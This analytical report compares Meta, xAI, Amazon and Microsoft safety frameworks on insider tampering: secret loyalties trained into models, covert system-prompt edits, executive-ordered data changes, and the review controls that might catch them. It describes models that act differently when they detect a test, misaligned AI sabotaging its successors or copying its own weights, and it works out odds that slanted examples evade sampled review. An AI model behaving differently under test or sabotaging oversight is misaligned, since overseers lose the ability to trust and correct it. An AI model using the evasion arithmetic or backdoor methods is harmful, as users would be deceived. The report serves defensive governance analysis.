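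One of Meta's results suggests that its tests could miss hidden behavior. Muse Spark's output mentioned a suspected test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. An insider could exploit the same ability by training a model to misbehave only when it detects no sign of a test. Meta acknowledged that behavioral tests alone can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

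In the other, more reassuring result, Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing noticeably worse at its main task. An elaborate secret loyalty, such as sabotaging a project over several days, might therefore show up as poor work. Recommending the same supplier whenever a customer asks takes much less skill, so a loyalty of that kind might not.

### Amazon, xAI and Microsoft

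In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model had not reached any of Amazon's three thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Two outside organizations checked parts of this work. Nemesys Insights ran a study of weapons risks with nearly 800 participants, and METR reviewed the results on automated AI research. These reviews make the findings about the model's abilities more credible, but they don't show who at Amazon can change the model's training.

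Krishna and colleagues raised the possibility that a misaligned AI system could commit "covert sabotage" while designing and training other models with little human oversight. An employee who controlled a system doing this work could do similar damage, because the system would already have permission to change the training of later models.

Amazon had earlier evaluated another model, Nova Premier, for the same three dangers. It describes Nova Premier as a teacher for smaller models, which learn from its answers. If someone secretly gave Nova Premier a bias, the smaller models might learn it even if nobody had tampered with their training code. A test of whether Nova Premier can help build a weapon wouldn't reveal the bias.

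xAI's model card for Grok 4 doesn't cover who could edit the training data. xAI's next release raises doubts about how strictly it follows its framework. In August 2025, a week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest on 71.9% of the questions. xAI's explanation was that the model was for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. The framework had no exception for coding models. If xAI can set aside a numerical limit this easily, a vaguer promise about insiders offers even less assurance.

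xAI also edited the Grok 4 card within two days of publishing it, removing the name of an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute. It didn't announce the edit or change the date on the card. Anyone who uses such documents to check a company's practices needs to know when they change, just as an investigator needs to know when someone edited a dataset.

In its framework, as quoted by METR, Microsoft promises to document each model's capabilities and limitations, including "factors affecting safe and secure use". This documentation is guidance for customers, and Microsoft could keep the promise without describing who inside the company can alter a model or who approves the changes.

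### xAI's claim that it could prevent theft

xAI offered no evidence for its August 2025 claim that it could keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, and two events soon made the claim hard to believe. On the day xAI published it, news broke that the company had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. The following week, Musk said that an engineer had downloaded and stolen xAI's entire code repository.

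The published conversations are fairly weak evidence, because a mistake on a website reveals little about how a company stores its weights. The alleged theft of code is more serious, because a criminal group that can't break into xAI could bribe or threaten an employee instead. A company that can't stop its own engineers from taking its code therefore can't confidently promise to stop determined outsiders.

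Musk's account, however, is about copying. An engineer who can download code may not be able to change it without review, so outsiders can infer little from the incident about xAI's protection against tampering. xAI could have supported its claim by letting an auditor comment publicly on its security, or by publishing the results of simulated break-ins with the sensitive details removed. It dropped the claim from its framework in June 2026.

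### How outside ratings treat security

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks records which of nine common elements each one contains, but does not grade their quality. The security element covers measures to keep unauthorized people away from the model weights. METR notes that the danger can come from insiders, but a company gets the same entry whether it addresses only theft or tampering as well. Meta's newer promise to prevent tampering would therefore not change its entry.

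In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. The domains include risk assessment and governance but not security, and the experts did not grade individual indicators, so the index has no separate grade for a company's protection against tampering.

| Company | METR: weight security | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: governance | Future of Life Institute: overall |
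|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Present | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Present | D | F | F |
| Amazon | Present | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Microsoft | Present | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades reflect Meta's April framework but not xAI's June revision, the first to name insiders as a threat.

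The institute advised Meta to set up audits of its framework and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. It considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but wrote that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company. An engineer who notices a suspicious change to a dataset may keep quiet after seeing Meta enforce such an agreement. The institute advised xAI to build a substantial safety team, because it had found no evidence of a meaningful one. Such a team could also give xAI more people able to recognize a suspicious change.

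### METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, deals with tampering more directly than METR's comparison does. In the August version, METR listed four goals for dealing with insiders: to protect the weights from them, to reduce "the risk of sabotage to model training and use", to stay aware of insider threats, and to make it less likely that a model copies its own weights out of the company. METR counted both humans and AI systems as possible insiders.

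The November version omits that list. Its imaginary company promises to meet at least RAND's third security level and asks outside experts to confirm that its measures against insiders work. This makes the newer text firmer about theft but less explicit about sabotage.

Both versions require "multi-party human approval" for any change to training datasets or to the systems that collect the data. This is a two-person rule, which even NIST's detailed advice on AI development does not recommend for training data. METR put it among the measures that a company would adopt once its models reached higher levels of risk, and by then an insider might already have altered the data. Several of the measures listed next to it restrict what AI systems may do, so METR may have been thinking mainly of a model that sabotages its successors.

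In November, METR added a quotation from an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, with four checks for the fine-tuning data that does most to shape a model's final behavior:

1. A person reads a random sample of each batch and investigates anything odd.
2. An AI model reviews a sample as well.
3. An AI model searches the data for signs of known ways to plant a backdoor.
4. A permanent record proves that the company trained the model on the same version that the reviewers inspected.

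The last check would stop an employee from editing the data after the review, which Amazon's framework doesn't rule out. METR also cites a Wired article about a real case, in which an intern tried to sabotage the training of AI models.

METR doesn't offer the template as a standard. It wrote in November that it did not believe the measures would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### The argument for secrecy

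Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details private. In its April report, Meta withheld part of the description of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse "to avoid disclosure that would weaken its protections", and the same reasoning applies to controls on insiders.

If a company announced that its reviewers read a random 2% of new training examples, an employee who wanted to add 60 slanted examples could calculate that all of them would escape review about 30% of the time (0.98^60). With ten examples, the figure would be about 82%, so the employee would know to work in small batches.

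This argument is weaker for basic facts that many employees already know. People who prepare training data know whether a second person has to approve their changes, so keeping the rule out of a public report hides it only from outsiders. That has some value, since an outsider could use the information to decide whom to bribe, but a rule that requires two people also makes bribery harder. Secrecy protects much more when few employees know the detail, such as which examples an auditor will read next month.

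### What companies could publish

A company could disclose the following without helping an insider much:

- whether changes to training data, training code, reward settings, system prompts and filters each need a second person's approval
- whether executives have to follow the same rules
- whether the company compares the data used in each training run with the approved version
- which outside experts have tested these controls, and on which systems
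- how many unauthorized changes the company found in the past year, and how many reached users

It could keep private the settings that trigger alarms, the way it chooses samples and the names of reviewers.

Amazon and Meta already publish some safety results without revealing how their safeguards work. Krishna and colleagues reported that Nova 2.0 Lite had helped participants with parts of planning a radiological attack, and that Amazon then improved its filters and monitoring for the subject. They did not disclose the filters' rules. Meta published how often Muse Spark refused dangerous chemical and biological requests but kept the design of its safeguards secret.

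A company could test its controls on insiders the same way, by asking trusted employees to slip 20 harmless changes into the training of test models and then reporting how many its reviewers caught. Customers would learn from a result of 17 out of 20 that the controls exist and usually work, while an attacker would learn little without knowing which three changes got through. A perfect score would still leave some doubt, since reviewers who miss 14% of such changes would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

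A very poor result would be riskier to publish, because potential attackers would learn that they were likely to succeed. The company could fix the problem first and later publish the results from before and after the fix, or show the first result only to an auditor or a regulator. Outside assessors could also use surveys to ask who can change a model's training data and with whose approval, which a company could answer in a few sentences. Cumming (2025) reported that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition.

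## The current frameworks compared on three cases of insider tampering

As of December 2026, the current frameworks are Meta's from April 2026, xAI's from June 2026 and Microsoft's from February 2026. Amazon appears to still use its original text from February 2025. The table applies the five questions for reading a framework to each text, and also records whether the company names tampering separately from theft.

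| Developer | What does it protect? | From whom? | Against which act? | By which controls? | When do they apply? | Is tampering named separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Model weights | "internal and external threat actors" | "exfiltration or tampering" | An undescribed baseline; "heightened access controls" for riskier models | Baseline for frontier models it releases; the rest after a high or critical rating | Yes, for weights |
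| xAI | Model weights; users' data and content | Insiders, state-sponsored attackers and others | "unauthorized transfer"; distillation | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | Now, whatever a model can do | No |
| Amazon | Weights and guardrails; in Appendix A, also code and data | A "malicious actor"; in Appendix A, external and internal threats | "unauthorized access" | Permission groups, a two-person rule for code, monitoring of employees' access | After a model reaches a danger threshold; Appendix A practices already apply | No |
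| Microsoft | Mainly weights; also unspecified "key assets" | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | "unauthorized access"; theft, in red-team exercises | Restricted access, encryption, layered defenses, red teams | Baseline for every screened model; the promise about insiders after a high rating | No |

Some of these promises may not apply to any model yet. Amazon says it will protect guardrails once a model reaches one of Amazon's three thresholds, but Krishna and colleagues found that Nova 2.0 Lite had reached none of them. Only the company-wide practices in Appendix A therefore apply to that model.

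Among the other large developers, Anthropic does name the threat. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not do much to cause a catastrophe, including through "unauthorized modification of models". Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are less clear about the threat. Google DeepMind (2025) described its security measures as preventing people from "exfiltrating model weights", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on security but no separate risk tier for insider tampering.

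The three cases below show what the four frameworks would mean in practice. In each, it matters whether a company committed to a measure or only described its current practice, because it can change that practice without breaking a commitment.

### An employee edits the system prompt

Suppose an employee with access to a chatbot's live settings adds an instruction to play down criticism of one company, without showing anyone. xAI says something similar happened to Grok twice in 2025.

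Amazon comes closest to covering this case. It commits to preventing "unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails" once a model reaches a threshold, but it's unclear whether a system prompt counts as a guardrail. Amazon's examples of safety measures include training, filters and data reviews, but not prompts. Its two-person rule for code check-ins would be more useful if Amazon stores its prompts with its code. Appendix A describes a deployment tool that makes updates easy to reverse, so staff could remove the line soon after someone noticed it. Amazon describes both the rule and the tool as current practices. Neither would help if employees can edit the prompt directly through a settings page.

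xAI writes that it manages access to its AI services through "least-privilege principles" and regular reviews. This is also a description, and it doesn't cover an employee whose job includes editing prompts. xAI monitors public comments on X for signs of critical incidents, so it might hear about a crude edit quickly. A subtle one might attract no comments.

Microsoft says it puts safeguards "at the infrastructure, model, and system layers". A system prompt belongs to the system layer, but this statement describes a general approach, and Microsoft has no rule about who may edit a prompt. Microsoft does commit to protecting high-risk models, which "will be subject to" protection against insider threats. However, a chatbot can mislead people about a company without having dangerous abilities, so the affected model might be rated low risk and fall outside this commitment.

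Meta's promise about tampering doesn't apply here, because the employee hasn't changed the weights. Meta also commits to updating a model's published safety report if something, such as a major incident, materially alters its risk assessment, but a biased line about one company probably wouldn't qualify.

A two-person rule would work well in this case. System prompts are short enough for a second person to read every word of a change and ask why it protects one company. The employee would then need an accomplice or a careless reviewer. But the rule would have to cover every way to change the live prompt. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, and by its own account someone got around it.

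### An engineer trains in a secret loyalty

Suppose an engineer with valid access to a fine-tuning dataset adds several thousand examples that train the model to promote one politician's interests when a user expresses certain views, and to behave normally otherwise. The engineer doesn't break into anything or copy any weights.

| Developer | Closest wording | Commitment or description? | Where it stops |
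|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A baseline protects weights from "exfiltration or tampering" | A commitment, worded as something Meta already does | The training system has permission to change the weights, and Meta promises no control over the data it uses |
| xAI | A Security Goal will cover "insider threats" | A commitment to keep and review a document | The document is private, and the only monitoring that xAI names for weights is for transfers |
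| Amazon | A data review aims to find data that could cause "unsafe behaviors" | A description of a current measure | Examples that look harmless may pass, and the two-person rule covers code |
| Microsoft | Security for high-risk models will protect against "insider threats" | A commitment | It starts after a high rating, and Microsoft's examples focus on access and theft |

Meta's wording fits best because the engineer means to change the weights without permission. If someone discovered the loyalty, Meta would struggle to argue that this was not tampering. But limits on access to the weights files wouldn't have stopped the engineer.

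xAI also states an objective for its models that doesn't help in this case. It wants them "to comply with their training, robustly resisting attempted manipulation". The aim is sensible when the manipulation comes from a user trying to get past the safeguards. A model with a secret loyalty would be complying with its training, however, and the more robust it was, the harder it might be for anyone to talk it out of the loyalty.

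The altered model might not get new safety tests either. Amazon re-evaluates deployed models before major updates that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example after significant fine-tuning that might affect the dangerous abilities it tracks. Recommending a politician requires no new ability, so the engineer's update might not meet either condition. xAI lists the release of any updated model as a possible reason for further tests, but says only that it "may" run them. New tests might also miss the change, since Lamerton and Roger found that even testers who knew what to look for often missed a hidden loyalty.

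Two-person approval would help here too, though less than with the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer overlooks the slanted examples one time in five, and that one colleague in a hundred would knowingly let them through. The engineer would then succeed about 21% of the time with one reviewer and about 4% with two who decide separately. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because two reviewers would often miss the same well-disguised example.

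The second person would need to approve the dataset as well as the launch of the training run. None of the four companies commits to this in its framework.

### An executive orders the change

In the third case, the executive in charge of AI development orders training to improve the model's answers to questions about public figures, and supplies a dataset that also contains the loyalty examples. A manager submits the request, a colleague approves it, and the training system accepts the dataset. Only the executive and one assistant know about the hidden behavior.

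It's not obvious that this counts as tampering, because the company's records would show an authorized change. But the reviewers agreed to what the request described, which didn't mention promoting a politician. The executive got permission for one thing through a proper process and then did another. If the executive had openly asked for the loyalty and everyone had agreed, the result might not be unauthorized under the company's rules, even though users would still be deceived.

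Microsoft has the most relevant safeguards. Its Executive Officers must check that staff made a "good faith attempt" to assess a model and reduce its risks before recommending deployment. This commitment has senior people checking their subordinates. To check senior people, Microsoft relies on independent internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting by employees, which it describes as existing arrangements. Microsoft doesn't say that auditors look at training data, so they might review the paperwork for this change and find nothing wrong.

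Meta's phrase "internal threat actors" could cover an executive. But the Chief AI Officer has authority over most of the safeguards and, with the Director of Alignment and Risk, must confirm each update to the framework. An executive in that position could therefore influence the rules too. Meta also promises to protect employees who "decline to engage in unlawful conduct". This would cover an engineer who refused the order if the order was illegal, but secretly favoring a politician might not be illegal. The promise also covers good-faith reports of non-compliance, which would help an engineer who recognized the change as tampering.

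Amazon's framework commits the company to having senior leaders approve the safety measures for a model that reaches a threshold and take part in the final decision to release it. This process depends on those leaders being trustworthy. Appendix A describes a culture in which employees "see something, say something" and escalate when in doubt. That might encourage an engineer who suspects tampering to speak up, but Amazon doesn't specify who should hear a complaint about a senior leader.

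xAI assigns "risk owners" to watch for critical incidents and lists "employee escalation" among its sources of warnings. It doesn't name the people who receive these warnings or say what happens if one of them is the suspect. Its commitment to cover insider threats could include executives, but the Security Goal is unpublished.

### Why a second approval may not be enough

The two-person rule is effective against the engineer because a second person has no particular reason to cooperate, but an executive can give that person one. If nine in ten employees would approve a plausible request from the head of their division, two reviewers would both approve it 81% of the time. Adding a third reviewer would reduce that only to 73%. The executive might also choose who reviews the request, or move it to another team after a refusal.

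Some reviewers would comply out of fear for their jobs, but many would have no reason to suspect anything. Executives routinely ask for changes to a model's behavior, and most of those requests are legitimate. A reviewer can't investigate the motives behind each one.

At least one approver should therefore be independent, meaning the executive can't fire them, set their pay or overrule them. A company could have this person report to a board committee, and let them see the full dataset and test a model trained on it. Outside auditors would be even more independent, but giving them access to training data would create another opportunity for theft.

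None of the four frameworks provides for an independent person to approve changes to training. This weakness is also common in other developers' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the updated frameworks of five developers, including Meta and xAI, sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of that company's April 2026 update, criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

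An independent approver also needs a standard to judge a change against. Without one, the executive can say that favoring a politician is a product decision, and the approver has no basis for refusing. A published specification of the model's behavior, like the one Meta promises, would provide that standard, but Meta doesn't say who must approve changes to it. An executive could try to change the specification first, though publishing the change would draw attention to what the executive wanted to hide.

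Anthropic plans to go further once its models can automate research. It would log all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders, and for training processes or data that conflict with its published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. This could reveal the loyalty even if every approval was in order, because the AI systems would compare the data itself with the constitution. An executive who controlled the monitoring could still switch it off or hide its findings, so someone independent would have to receive the alerts.

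People who prepare the data may notice a problem before any approver does, so they need somewhere to report it. Microsoft's anonymous channel is the clearest of the four companies' arrangements, since Meta plans to send reports to its Chief AI Officer even when they are about that officer. Anthropic avoids a similar problem by requiring that at least one board member receive any report about the conduct of the officer who runs its policy. It doesn't state the same rule for reports about its chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible noncompliance.

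These measures depend on one another. An approver without a specification has little to enforce, and employees who don't know what the model should do may not recognize a bad order. Even with all three measures, a determined chief executive with a loyal board could probably tamper with a model. But more people would have to cooperate, and some would not depend on the executive for their jobs.

### Does it matter whether a framework names tampering?

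A company with strong access controls could argue that naming tampering separately is only a matter of wording, and Amazon's framework supports this view. It doesn't mention tampering, but its two-person rule would make it harder for an employee to alter training code. Meta's framework names tampering but describes no specific control that would prevent it. On this evidence alone, someone might reasonably prefer Amazon's protections.

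The argument is also convincing for attacks on the weights files. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to its weights. The stated purpose was to reduce the risk of theft, but the same requirement would hinder someone who wanted to replace a checkpoint. If one control stops both acts, it matters little in practice which one the company had in mind.

The argument is much less convincing for the engineer with valid access, who would pass every access check. Change control could help, but the company would still have to decide which changes need approval. A security team worried about theft will naturally start with the weights, but an insider could also tamper with datasets, reward settings and prompts, which is a reason to include them.

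The name of a threat can also influence how a company tests its defenses. Microsoft's red teams try to steal weights and xAI monitors for transfers, so neither measure is likely to catch an engineer who only adds examples. By contrast, Meta's report on Muse Spark, published three weeks after its framework first mentioned tampering, lists controls that would also work against tampering with weights. This doesn't prove that the word led to the controls, since Meta may have had them for years before it changed the wording, but it does make Meta's promise easier to check.

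Whether a framework names tampering therefore doesn't show whether the company has good controls against it. The wording matters most for training data and prompts, because they are the least likely to be protected from tampering by measures meant to stop theft.

### Is it fair to judge these frameworks on insiders?

The frameworks may not have been meant to cover insider tampering, and much of each text supports that reading. Amazon's thresholds are for abilities that could cause "significant harm to the public if misused", and Microsoft tracks abilities that "could be misused to threaten national security". xAI says it focuses particularly on malicious use and attempts to get around its safeguards. When Meta tests safeguards on a closed model, it imagines "adversaries with API-level access", meaning people who can send the model requests but can't retrain it.

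Companies also have a good reason to keep their frameworks narrow. Amazon can't usefully list every way an employee might damage the company, and a biased answer about printers doesn't belong in a framework that covers risks as severe as nerve agents. Meta writes that harms outside its criteria are "addressed through other safety and integrity processes". Those processes might include strict rules for system prompts, so the absence of such rules from the framework doesn't prove that Meta has none.

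This defense is fair for the edited prompt. Most such edits would embarrass a company without causing a catastrophe, and a public chatbot's users may notice them. It would be unreasonable to call a framework for severe risks a failure for omitting them. xAI's omission is harder to excuse, though, because system prompts are one of its main safeguards.

The defense is weaker for secret loyalties. A model that secretly served one person while governments and companies relied on it could cause harm on the scale these frameworks are meant to address. The frameworks also no longer deal only with outsiders. Meta, xAI and Microsoft now include loss of control over AI, which can happen without any attacker. Microsoft and xAI promise protection against insiders, Meta against "internal" attackers, and Amazon describes protection against internal threats. Since all four frameworks address insiders, readers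 can reasonably ask what those insiders might do.

METR describes frameworks of this kind as protocols for evaluating severe risks and reducing them through "information security measures, deployment safeguards, and accountability practices". All three could fail to stop a secret loyalty. An insider could exploit a gap in security to build the loyalty into a model, the deployment tests could miss it, and the model could then serve the executive whom the accountability practices should restrain. If a company thinks such loyalties are too unlikely or far off to include, it could explain that judgment, as Cohere did when it left out research on catastrophic risks.

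A company could also state in one sentence which insiders its framework excludes. In May 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, which it required for models above certain danger thresholds. The change narrowed Anthropic's commitment, but readers of the policy could see which insiders the standard did not cover. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft have not said in their frameworks whether they mean to exclude an insider who changes a model through its training data.
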